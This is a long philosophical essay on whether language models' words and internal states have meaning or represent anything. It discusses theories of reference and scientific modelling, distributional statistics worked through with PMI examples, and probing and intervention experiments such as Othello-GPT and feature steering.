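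However, Grindrod's distinction between the two models is less sharp than he needs. A bigram model outputs "York" after "New" because the two words often occur together in its corpus, and they occur together because people use them to talk about a city. The function of "New York" is therefore part of the explanation here too. A program that looked at two preceding words, or fifty, would capture more of the reasons people have for using a word, but the theory doesn't specify how much is enough. A photocopier also reproduces words because readers have a use for them, without analysing anything. Millikan's theory may therefore imply that the bigram model's words are meaningful too. That would be a strange result if "meaningful" meant that the program understands something, but it is acceptable if it means only that "York" in the output is the English name of a city. Grindrod notes that a word's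 function explains its reproduction differently in models and people, since a model has to analyse an enormous record of past use.

### "That" and "this"

This approach has more difficulty with words whose reference changes with the situation. Earlier uses of "Paris" determine what it refers to, but "that" refers to something different nearly every time, and many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines what. Grindrod points out that philosophers who disagree usually appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what stands out to the people present, and that language models have little or no access to these. He therefore leaves this case open.

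He ends with a suggestion drawn from Michaelson and Ethan Nowak. In an example of David Kaplan's, a man points behind him without looking, to where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has always hung, and says that "that" is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the century. Somebody has replaced it with a picture of the politician Spiro Agnew, so the man intends to refer to Carnap's picture but points at Agnew's. Michaelson and Nowak propose that "that" has both references, one belonging to the speaker's report of his own thought and the other to the public object he has produced. If so, a chatbot's "that" could have the second kind of reference without the first.

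The suggestion works best when the conversation supplies something for the word to refer to. If a user writes that her boiler makes a banging noise and the chatbot answers "That is usually trapped air", "that" most obviously refers to the noise. The suggestion doesn't help if a chatbot outputs "That is beautiful" when the conversation contains nothing the word could refer to. But the same would be true of a letter that contained only those words, unless its writer had something in mind. Green makes a similar point about "The metal is not warm enough", which means one thing to a cook keeping a plate warm and another to a blacksmith. A model may have no project that settles which meaning applies, but the person who asked the question usually does.

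### Models that take images and use tools

Grindrod says that language models are "only ever consumers" because they have contact with things only through other people's words. That was a reasonable description of systems that received only text. Many current models also accept photographs, search databases and operate software, so the claim may not apply to them.

Evans's producers get information from the thing itself, can recognise it again, and add information that others take up. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot a photograph of her new dog, says he is called Biscuit, and later sends a picture of three dogs and asks which one is him. If the chatbot picks out Biscuit and remarks that he has started to limp, it has learned something about him that nobody wrote down. The photograph links it causally to the dog, much as it would link a friend abroad who had never met him. If the woman then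 tells the vet about the limp, the chatbot will have contributed to what people know about Biscuit.

Unless the system stores notes or pictures, it won't recognise Biscuit in a new conversation, whereas the friend abroad will. The model learned the word "limp" from other people, but so did the friend. By Evans's criteria, such a system seems to be a minor and temporary producer of Biscuit's name.

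Models that use tools provide a clearer case. A programmer asks a model to reorganise some software, and the model creates a file, names it "invoice_checks" and runs the program in it. The model can find the file again, discover an error in it and report the error, and the programmer's colleagues will use the name from then on. Here the model introduced the name and deals more directly with the file than anyone else does. That doesn't show that the model intended to refer to the file, but Evans's distinction was about who supplies a naming practice with information. Models are still consumers of nearly all the names they use, including "Aristotle", but no longer because of something that every language model lacks.

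Images also make it somewhat easier to tell what "that" refers to. When a user circles part of a photograph and asks what it is, the circle serves as pointing, so "that" in the model's answer, "That is a fuse box", refers to the circled part.

### Grindrod's conclusion in separate words

Grindrod concludes that a language model can produce sentences that have their ordinary English meanings, and are true or false accordingly, even if no state of the model is about anything in the way a thought is. If "meaningful", "intentional" and "representational" are synonyms, as the footnote stipulates, this becomes the claim that a system with nothing intentional in it can produce intentional text, which sounds like a contradiction. Grindrod avoids this by distinguishing "mental intentionality" from "linguistic intentionality". Using "meaningful" for the words and "intentional" for the mind would also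 have avoided it.

"Representational" causes more trouble, because his own theories separate it from "meaningful". On Millikan's account, the function of the imperative mood is to get hearers to comply, so a command can be meaningful without being true or false. Chatbots often produce instructions such as "Save the file before you restart", so we can find meaningful outputs that are not representational in this sense without accepting expressivism about morality.

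A model's internal states still matter to Grindrod's argument. He grants that the version of Evans's theory he uses places a mental condition on speakers, who must store and draw on the information that belongs to a name. A model's words would qualify on that theory only if something inside the model stores that information. Whether those internal states *represent* Aristotle, or merely record which words go with "Aristotle", is a question about representation, and showing that the output is good English doesn't answer it.

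## What a statistical model of text represents

We can ask what a language model as a whole represents before asking what its internal states represent. Philosophers of science ask this about scientific models, such as equations for a pendulum or a scale model of a bay. They call the model the *source* and what it represents the *target*. Users study the source to draw conclusions about the target, as a sailor does with a chart.

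### What makes a model a model of something

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* compares three kinds of theory about what determines a model's target. On *content-views*, a model represents only things that resemble it in the relevant respects. Misrepresentation is a problem for such views, because they imply that a very bad map of Lisbon is not a map of Lisbon.

On *intention-views*, the target is whatever the user takes the model to stand for. These views allow a map to represent a place inaccurately, but they also imply that no one can misuse a map. If a man deliberately uses a map of Lisbon to find his way around Brussels, they imply that he is using an inaccurate map of Brussels, whereas Ruyant thinks he is misusing a map of Lisbon.

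Ruyant prefers *norm-views*, on which a model represents the things it can appropriately be used to draw conclusions about. The model's makers, an institution or settled practice can establish which uses are appropriate. For example, the Lotka-Volterra equations represent predators and their prey because scientists accept that use, even if they fit some populations badly.

### Ruyant's answer for language models

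The obvious thing for a language model to represent is language. Ruyant takes this to mean the grammatical and conceptual rules that a competent speaker follows, and he accepts that there is some evidence that models represent them. For example, parts of BERT's attention mechanism correspond to particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object.

Developers filter the training text, favouring texts that resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia and removing those that contain insults or sexual words, so it may not be a fair sample of English. The text also contains many facts, and a model can reproduce ones that nobody needs to know to speak English, such as the International Astronomical Union's removal of Pluto from its list of planets in 2006. Post-training then adds the habits of a helpful assistant. Ruyant concludes that users rely on a mixture of all these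 things and not on the structure of a language.

Users can't solve this by assuming that the model resembles a language, because nobody can specify how billions of weights are supposed to match English. Engineers who use a scale model of San Francisco Bay, by contrast, know that the flow of water in the model has to match the flow in the bay, even though they may not know the laws of fluid mechanics.

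The other candidate is the world. If the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet", the output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for the English word "planet". Ruyant thinks it stands for the word, for three reasons:

- Many tokens are only pieces of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these don't stand for parts of anything in the world.
- Developers train the models on texts. If they had wanted a model of the world, they would have used data about the world, as chemists use data about molecules.
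- The makers call these systems models of language, not models of the world.

He grants that these reasons are debatable, and none is very strong. The letters of "planet" don't stand for parts of planets either, but the printed word still refers to planets. A historian who models a plague from parish registers is modelling the plague, not the registers. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the name reflects what developers once hoped to model, not what the systems are. According to the paper, they model texts, or more precisely the world as people have experienced it and recorded it in texts.

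Ruyant concludes that each language model represents a class of *appropriate* texts. The model's makers create this class when they choose the training texts and decide which answers to reward. A user can then work out how a text would continue if it met the makers' standards.

When someone talks to a chatbot, the text is usually an imaginary member of this class. Ruyant compares the outputs to props in a game of make-believe, in which the user's imagination connects the words to the world. An imaginary text can become a real one, for example when a woman sends a generated email as her own. Similarly, engineers can build a bridge they first imagined with the help of a model.

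This theory implies that people misuse a chatbot when they ask it about the world and take its answers as statements of fact. That is hard to maintain on a norm-view, since settled practice can determine what a model is for, and asking chatbots factual questions is now an ordinary use that developers encourage. Ruyant says that vendors may be inviting misuse and that the norms also depend on whether a model is adequate to the task. But this defence weakens as the answers become more reliable.

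A norm-view also allows the same network to have different targets in different practices. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) considers whether linguists could use language models to study linguistic performance (how people actually speak), linguistic competence (what they know about their language) or how children acquire a language. If linguists established such a practice, the same network could represent a child's learning when they use it and appropriate emails when other people use it.

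All of this is representation *for users*, so any intentionality it involves is derived, like a map's. Even if Ruyant is right that a language model represents texts for its users, a state inside the model could still be about planets. If the model instead represents the world for its users, it doesn't follow that it has thoughts about the world.

### Counting which words occur together

To find out whether a language model could represent anything in its own right, it helps to know what information its training text contains. The basic idea comes from *distributional semantics*, an approach to meaning that goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and John Firth in the 1950s. Its central hypothesis is that we can represent a word's meaning by its distribution, the contexts in which it occurs. Grindrod describes early systems that gave each word a list of counts, such as how often "dog" occurred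 near "bark".

Raw counts give too much weight to common words, because "the" occurs near nearly everything. Researchers therefore often use *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the probability of finding words x and y together, and P(x) P(y) is what that probability would be if the words were independent. The score is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if equally often, and negative if less often.

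Word2vec, a program from 2013, seems to work quite differently. One version gives each word a vector *w* and each neighbouring word a vector *c*. For every pair it finds in the text, it also makes *k* fake pairs by choosing neighbours at random. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product *w · c* is high for real pairs and low for fake ones. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which vectors do this best. They found that for each pair

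w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So word2vec was approximating a table of PMI scores, shifted by a constant, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair. With fewer dimensions, the fit is approximate, and it is better for frequent pairs than for rare ones.

### Three towns on a road

Suppose towns A, B and C lie along a road in that order, and a collection of travel writing mentions them in pairs. A and B occur together 40 times, B and C 40 times, and A and C 10 times.

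That makes 90 pairs, or 180 if we count each pair in both directions, as "A near B" and "B near A". A and C each occur in 50 pairs and B occurs in 80. Using logarithms to base 2, the scores are

PMI(A, B) = log₂ [ (40 × 180) / (50 × 80) ] = log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85

PMI(A, C) = log₂ [ (10 × 180) / (50 × 50) ] = log₂ 0.72 ≈ −0.47

| Pair | Times together | Times expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
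| A and B | 40 | 22.2 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 40 | 22.2 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 10 | 13.9 | −0.47 |

If writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together, A and C are the furthest apart, so B lies between them. A reader can work this out even if no text states the order of the towns. But the scores don't show which end of the road is further north, and they would be the same if the towns lay along a river. The inference also depends on the assumption about writers. If B were a famous spa that visitors from both A and C liked to write about, it could have the same scores without lying between them.

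### Whether form alone can yield meaning

The argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, which Bender and Koller made with their octopus, has roughly these steps:

1. A text-only model receives only linguistic form, that is, sequences of tokens.
2. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
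4. Therefore, a text-only model cannot learn meaning.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the argument some support by describing what a model learns. Schüle says that a single vector is just a set of numbers and becomes meaningful only through its relations to other vectors. Bertrand Russell thought that people know some things by acquaintance, as when they see a chair and call it "this chair". A text-only model has no such knowledge because it lacks perception, and Schüle adds that nothing in it corresponds directly to an external reality.

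Grindrod answers a related argument, that a system trained only to predict words must be insensitive to their meanings. He points out that word vectors have proved useful for many tasks that involve meaning, such as translation and identifying the intended sense of an ambiguous word. This is good evidence that distribution reflects meaning, but it doesn't show that distribution connects words to the things they refer to. A system could learn that "Memphis" and "Nashville" are similar words without any information about which cities they name.

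A more direct reply denies the third step. Like Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with astronomy, it relies on the fact that causes leave traces in their effects. The *hidden variable* in the travel writing is the order of the towns, and the pattern of names gives it away. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) applies this idea to language as a whole. It treats each sentence as a sample that depends on the unobserved experiences of the society that produced it, and argues that a language model implicitly models the output of this process. In simplified form, if *m* is a text and *x* is the experience behind it, a model trained on text learns to approximate

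p(m) = Σₓ p(m | x) p(x)

Here p(m | x) is the probability that people with experience *x* would write *m*.

Experimental evidence shows that text contains information of this kind. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) scored how similar the contexts of 50 large US cities' names were in paragraphs from three American newspapers. They arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar contexts were close together. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*, where 1 would be a perfect match. When 28 students in Memphis marked the cities from memory, the correlation was 0.56.

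Newspaper reports often begin with the name of a city and its state. Louwerse and Zwaan worried that shared state names might explain the result, so they also counted how often the city names occurred within a few words of each other in a collection of about a trillion words. The correlation was 0.32. The information is therefore real but rather imprecise, and as with the road, the counts would fit a map with north and south reversed equally well.

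Months provide a clearer case. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that if this holds exactly, the two main coordinates of month number *m* are, apart from scale,

(cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12)

Karkada and colleagues found that the twelve months are represented as evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order, both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. When the word vectors had a moderate number of dimensions, the circle remained even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words too. "January" might occur near "snow" and "July" near "beach", for example, so the order of the months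 is also reflected in the other words they occur with.

Some hidden variables leave fewer traces. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that traditional distributional models could reproduce maps only if the place names occurred together directly. In the example of the road, deleting the sentences that mention two towns would remove all evidence of the towns' order.

The third step of the argument is therefore false if it means that text contains no information about anything outside language. But this doesn't show that a model can learn meanings. The order of the months is plausibly part of what their names mean, but the location of Memphis is a fact about the city, and the habit of putting state names after city names is only newspaper style. As with "athlete" and "tall", frequency alone doesn't distinguish meaning from fact or style.

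### The same counts without a road

Now suppose a computer program prints a triangle with a circle 40 times, a circle with a square 40 times and a triangle with a square 10 times, because a programmer chose these numbers arbitrarily. The scores are again 0.85, 0.85 and −0.47, and word2vec could learn the same vectors as before. But there is no road, and the shapes don't stand for anything.

This supports part of the form-only argument. The scores alone can't make a symbol stand for a town, since the triangle has the same scores as "A". A reader who recovers the order of the towns also relies on knowing that the texts are about towns and that writers often mention neighbours together. Many combinations of experiences and ways of writing about them add up to the same p(m), so learning p(m) perfectly isn't enough to learn which combination produced it.

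The travel writing can still carry information about the road. If we consider each of the three towns equally likely to be in the middle, our uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If writers reliably mention neighbours together, the scores for the travel writing remove all of this uncertainty. The scores for the shapes remove none, because the programmer would have chosen the same numbers whichever town was in the middle. So identical scores can carry different amounts of information about the road, depending on how they were produced.

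Whether anyone can read the symbols also makes no difference. If someone replaced "A", "B" and "C" in the travel writing with a triangle, a circle and a square, the result could look exactly like the program's output. But the counts would still depend on the road, and would have been different if B had not been in the middle. What people call "mere form" may therefore carry a good deal of information about the world, even though an observer with only the symbols couldn't tell what the information was about.

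Symbols that aren't about anything can still have hidden structure, so a clear geometrical pattern is not a sign that symbols have a subject matter. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) applied the same kind of analysis as Karkada and colleagues to the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The chords formed circles that reflect the *circle of fifths*, an arrangement of keys in which each is a fifth above the last. The average match between the predicted and actual positions was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Storan and colleagues also used four old astronomy books to place objects in the night sky, and the average match with their true positions was 0.55. The chords fit much better, but a C major chord doesn't refer to anything, and its position on the circle reflects how Bach put chords together.

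Fiction is a different case, because its words can be about places that don't exist. According to *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, the co-occurrences of city names in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* predict where the cities lie in Middle Earth. The counts carry information about the geography Tolkien imagined, because that geography affected what he wrote. So a map can emerge from a text about places even if those places don't exist.

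Matching counts are easy to produce for three shapes but not for all of English. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a text with the statistics of English had been produced without a world like ours, so we have good reason to think that the training text carries information about the world. But the statistics still aren't sufficient to attach words to things. Karkada and colleagues note that in their theory, shifting the whole calendar around the circle leaves the statistics of the months unchanged. In real text, "December" occurs near "Christmas", which helps to determine where on the circle it belongs, but "Christmas" is also a word that has to be attached to something.

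The scores of a model trained on the travel writing carry information about the road, but that doesn't settle whether the model *represents* the road. On their own, the scores, like tree rings, can't be wrong. Suppose a railway company starts running cheap excursions between A and C, and writers begin to mention those two towns together more than any others. A reader who still assumes that writers mention neighbouring towns together most often will draw the wrong conclusion about the road. The scores will correctly reflect the new texts, and they would be wrong about the road only if their function were to show the order of the towns.

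The shapes also can't show that the model trained on the travel writing doesn't represent the road. A model trained on the shapes could have exactly the same internal states, but Dennett's vending machine example showed that identical states can differ in derived content. If history or use can also determine content that nobody assigns, the model trained on the travel writing may represent the road while its twin represents nothing. To decide whether it does, we would have to find out whether it uses the arrangement of its vectors as a stand-in for the arrangement of the towns, and whether training gave it the function of matching the road or only of matching the texts.

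## How to test whether an internal state represents something

Engineers would say, using the word loosely, that the model trained on travel writing represents the three towns. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that people in machine learning sometimes define what networks do as "representation learning". In that sense a language model has representations by definition, so there is nothing to test.

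Linguists face a related problem when they say that models represent grammatical structure. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Tommi Buder-Gröndahl argues that some readings of this claim make it trivially true, others make it trivially false, and a reading in between is surprisingly hard to find. For example, the claim that BERT represents the subject of a sentence could mean only that someone could work out the subject from BERT's activations, but the same is true of a text file that contains the sentence. If the claim means that BERT contains a tree diagram with a branch labelled "subject", as in a linguistics textbook, nobody expects to find one.

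Jacqueline Harding looked for a middle ground in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). As Yetman reports, she holds that a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three conditions:

- *Information.* The pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use.* The system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation.* The pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

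Millière and Buckner show how to apply such conditions to grammatical number. The hypothesis is that when a model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and is about to output "are", one of its internal states represents the subject as plural.

### Reading number off the activations

To test the information condition, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a feature of the input from the model's activations. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) sets out the general method. For grammatical number, researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and record the activations *h* at one layer. A simple probe computes

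w · h + b

and answers PLURAL if the result is positive and SINGULAR if it is negative. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the answers match the labels as often as possible, while the language model itself stays as it was. The researchers then try the probe on new sentences. These should include both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the number of the nearest noun.

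If half of the subjects are plural, we start with one bit of uncertainty about whether a given subject is singular or plural. If a probe always classifies the subject correctly from the activations, then knowing the activations removes all of that uncertainty.

A probe can predict a linguistic property from a language model's activations even if the model learned nothing about that property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves, under a mild assumption, that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A network can't add information about a sentence, and it loses none if different sentences always produce different activations. The words "The keys to the cabinet" show that the subject is plural, so the activations they produce must contain that information too. The same would be true of a network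 with random weights, as long as it gave different sentences different activations. It therefore makes sense to train a second probe on an untrained network. If both probes do equally well, their success gives no reason to think that the language model learned anything about number.

The same paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can build, while Yetman and Harding prefer small ones. They disagree because they want to measure different things. A weak probe underestimates how much information is present, but a powerful one may extract it by a calculation that the model's later layers can't do. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where you can surely follow the clues if a child can, but may get stuck even if a clever adult can follow them. Success with a small probe is therefore good evidence that the model *could* use the information. Failure is poor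 evidence that it couldn't, so he recommends trying several kinds of probe. The small probe is the right choice for questions about representation, because information that the model can't use will not explain what it does.

Even a small probe shows only that information is available to later layers, not that they use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that usually accompanies the feature. If most of the plural subjects in the training sentences began with "the" and most of the singular ones with "a", a probe could do well by detecting the article. Yetman answers that an indirect correlation is still a correlation, and that cells in the visual cortex, which respond most directly to patterns on the retina, also provide information about objects. An indirect correlation is enough for the information condition, but it doesn't show which of the correlated features the state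 represents. By itself, a successful probe establishes only natural meaning in Grice's sense.

Researchers still often conclude that a model represents something because they can decode it from the model's internal states. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) studies how BERT processes four basic sentence patterns, such as those that distinguish "She gave him a book" from "She read a book". From the second layer onwards, a linear probe could tell the patterns apart using the vector of any of the main words. The paper concludes that language models "develop internal representations that mirror theoretically relevant linguistic abstractions". But it used only probes, measures of clustering, visualisations and an analysis of attention, which observe a network without changing it, so its results support the information condition but don't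 show whether the use condition is met.

A probe is also limited to the categories that researchers give it. In *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (2024), Buder-Gröndahl used a method that needs no labels and builds a structure for each sentence from BERT alone. He compared these structures with Universal Dependencies, a standard scheme for describing how the words in a sentence depend on one another. He found several major discrepancies, which correspond to nothing in linguistic theory, and he asks whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT. A probe trained to find subjects could be highly accurate even if BERT doesn't divide up sentences as linguists do.

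### Changing the number inside the model

To test the use condition, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. In a toy example with only two activations, suppose *h* is (3, 1) and the probe has *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0. The probe's result is 3 − 1 = 2, which means PLURAL. Subtracting *w* from *h* once changes the result to 0, which erases the grammatical number, and subtracting it twice changes the result to −2, which reverses it.

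| State | Activations | w · h | Probe's reading | Sum of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | 2 | PLURAL | 4 |
| Erased | (2, 2) | 0 | none | 4 |
| Reversed | (1, 3) | −2 | SINGULAR | 4 |

If the model uses information about the subject's number to choose a verb, then erasing that information should stop it from reliably preferring "are" to "is" after a plural subject, and reversing it should make the model prefer "is". Reversal is the better test, because many kinds of damage would make a model worse at choosing verbs, but few would make it choose the verb that fits a singular subject. Millière and Buckner cite an erasure experiment by Lasri and colleagues (2022), in which removing number information impaired agreement.

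The last column of the table matters because the same activations may carry other information. Suppose another probe uses their sum to tell whether the sentence is a question. The sum stays at 4, so that information survives. Harding's *control condition* requires an intervention on one property to leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly as they were. If it doesn't, the verb may have changed because the intervention disrupted something other than number.

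Sometimes an intervention has no effect even though the model uses the information, because the model has a second copy elsewhere. Yetman compares this to a house burned down by a kitchen fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Unlike a fire investigator, a researcher can repeat the event, running the model on the same sentence with either copy or both removed.

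### Tracing an error to a wrong value

Suppose a model outputs the wrong verb for 50 sentences out of 1,000, including "The keys to the cabinet is". The probe reads the subject's number incorrectly in 40 of those 50 cases, but in only 10 of the other 950. This makes it plausible that a wrong internal value often causes the wrong verb. Millière and Buckner propose then shifting the activations to the correct value, while leaving the other information intact, and checking whether the model now outputs "are". If it does, they say, we have defeasible evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject's number.

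Both steps are necessary. A strong enough push towards PLURAL might produce "are" regardless of what caused the original mistake. And if the probe reads PLURAL while the model outputs "is", later layers are probably misusing a correct value.

Yetman thinks a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. By "robust" he means that the behaviour survives small changes in conditions. He leaves misrepresentation out of his own account, and argues that a system can succeed with a partly incorrect representation and fail with a correct one. A map of Toronto that is accurate only for the highways will serve a driver who keeps to them, but a fully accurate map will reliably get her lost if she always holds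 it the wrong way round.

These examples show that a map's errors don't always explain a driver's failures. But the condition Harding states requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the first map does misrepresent the side streets. Without such a requirement, Yetman's four conditions may also count Ramsey's firing pin as a representation. The pin's movement carries information about whether someone has pulled the trigger, and it makes the gun fire, in rain, darkness or fine weather. Yetman introduces representations as proxies that a system processes over time, so he could answer that the pin isn't one, but his four conditions don't require such a proxy.

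One objection to tying representation to a task, as Harding does, is that a representation should help explain behavior on more than one task. If a driver has a map of Toronto, it should help explain how she finds her way between any two points in the city, not just on one trip. Similarly, if a state represents PLURAL, we would expect it to affect more than the choice between "is" and "are".

### Othello-GPT

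The best-known application of these tests is to a network that learned only the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own discs, and then turns the captured discs over. A move is legal only if it captures at least one disc, so knowing which moves are legal requires knowing who holds which squares. A list of moves does not show this directly.

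Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of lists of Othello moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", with no information about the rules or the board. Yetman reports that at its best it continued games with a legal move 99.99% of the time. To find out whether it had memorised sequences, Li and colleagues trained it again on data that lacked a quarter of the tree of possible games, then tested it on ordinary games. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time.

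They also trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but only non-linear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) used the same network but classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, and a linear probe succeeded.

It is easy to see how the choice of categories could make this difference. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when the product

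m × t

is 1, and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only add up its inputs with weights, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* separates the two cases. If the network records *m* and *t*, a linear probe for black and white will therefore fail although the information is all there.

Nanda and colleagues then added a vector to the activations at each layer to flip one square from "yours" to "mine", or the other way round. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The list of moves in the input stayed the same, so the change must have come from the internal state. This is strong evidence that the state meets the use condition.

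In a sense the experiment also produces misrepresentation, because the internal board no longer matches the game and the network outputs moves that fit the false board. But the experimenters caused that error, so applying Millière and Buckner's test would also require checking whether the network's own rare illegal moves result from squares it had encoded wrongly.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT to illustrate how probes bear on theories of representation. They say that if representing something is a matter of carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Tree rings are a reason to doubt that account of representation, since they carry information about a tree's age but don't seem to represent it. The interventions on Othello-GPT, rather than the probes, make it a better case of representation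 than tree rings.

Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game the network often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. By then nearly every empty square is a legal move, so the network can do well without computing which player holds each square. Millière and Buckner cite two 2024 studies, one by jylin04 and colleagues and one by Vafa and colleagues, as evidence that the network learned a "bag of heuristics". This is a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, whose results the network combines into a prediction that is nearly always right. For example, it might have one rule for captures along the top edge and an unrelated rule for the same kind of capture along the side, whereas a person who knew the game would use a single rule for both.

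The interventions still show that the network uses its record of the board, although it builds that record with heuristics. But the heuristics count against the stronger claim that the network has one coherent model of Othello, and they show that near-perfect play is weak evidence for that claim.

Millière and Buckner say there is also no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out possible continuations to find a winning one. It may just have learned which moves suit which boards. But they mention a transformer trained on chess that looks several moves ahead, so the limitation doesn't seem to apply to transformers in general.

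### Whether the model merely looks up answers

A sceptic may suspect that a language model has stored a huge number of inputs with suitable outputs and needs no representations. Yetman calls this the view that models are *look-up tables*. A look-up table works only for the inputs it stores, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for cases in which models succeed on inputs they can't have stored, such as the games missing from Othello-GPT's training data.

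Yetman's other main case is a colour experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022). They gave a language model sixty examples, each pairing a colour's name with a code of three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue, such as 255, 165, 0 for orange. The examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were random. The score may understate the model's ability, since "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red". Patel and Pavlick then rotated all the codes, so that every colour had a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same. The training text was unlikely to contain these new pairs, yet the model scored 36%. Yetman infers that it had learned something about the structure of colour space.

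One reply is that models use approximate look-up. A crude translation program might store "kitten" with the French "chaton" but have no entry for "kitty". It could match the two English words by their shared letter pairs, "ki", "it" and "tt", and so translate "kitty" correctly without knowing anything about cats. Yetman answers that such a program compares inputs with stored representations of their features, so it isn't an alternative to his view. He responds similarly to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's comparison of a chatbot to a blurry image of the web, since compressing text may be how a model forms representations. These answers protect his thesis but also weaken it, because a sceptic who says that models only match patterns of letters could accept that they represent patterns of letters.

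A more serious gap is that ruling out look-up tables doesn't leave representation as the only possible explanation, although Yetman says at one point that it does. In another of Yetman's examples, Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school, and she has never driven to the school from there. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map. But she may also have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. In those last two cases, she follows neither a stored route nor a map.

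He accepts that behaviour alone can never show whether a model has representations, so he turns to probes and interventions. The results for Othello-GPT support his view. For the colours, he cites only the model's answers, so the model may be using a structural shortcut that involves no representation. His conclusion that representations explain *part* of what language models do is still reasonable, because the experiments on grammatical number tested language models, not just a network that plays a game.

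### Interventions on larger models

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained a second network to describe the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, as combinations of many simpler patterns, called features. One feature corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to brain science. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its original value, Claude mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even described itself as the bridge. When asked for the most interesting science, Claude normally answered "physics", but it answered "neuroscience" when they held the brain-science feature at a high value.

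Yetman thinks these patterns appear to satisfy all four of his conditions. There is good evidence that they carry information and have some causal influence. But setting a pattern to ten times its original value is far from normal operation, so the result shows what the pattern can do more clearly than what it usually does. To show that Claude ordinarily uses the pattern, one would want to remove it while Claude answers a question about the bridge and see whether the answer gets worse.

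The misrepresentation condition is harder to apply. The output "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is false, but this doesn't show that the internal pattern misrepresents anything. A pattern that only stands for the bridge can't be true or false, just as the bridge's name can't. If the pattern's content is that the conversation is about the bridge, then the researchers made it false by strengthening the pattern during a conversation about something else. Observing how the pattern responds to text isn't enough to decide which content it has. Yetman also notes some evidence that probes detect representations more reliably than this method of finding patterns does.

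Millière and Buckner cite more recent evidence from research on grammar. Boguraev and colleagues (2025) studied sentences such as "What did she put on the table?", in which "what" supplies the object missing after "put". Using causal interventions, they found that language models process several English constructions of this type using shared structure. This is evidence that the structure carries information and that the models use it. It also fits Yetman's demand for generality, because one mechanism helps to explain how a model handles several kinds of sentence. To support a claim of misrepresentation, researchers would also have to show that the model's mistakes with such sentences result from wrong values in that mechanism.

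### What the tests take for granted

Researchers can say that a probe has found a *wrong* value only if they have already decided what the state is supposed to stand for. Millière and Buckner report a similar objection from David Chalmers, who says that the misrepresentation condition is less a principle that determines content than a test that a good theory of content should pass. Millière and Buckner agree, and say that researchers can use the check on errors as a diagnostic only once a theory has supplied a content and a standard of correctness. Without such a theory, they say, the tests can't distinguish a representation from a state that merely passes on a causal effect.

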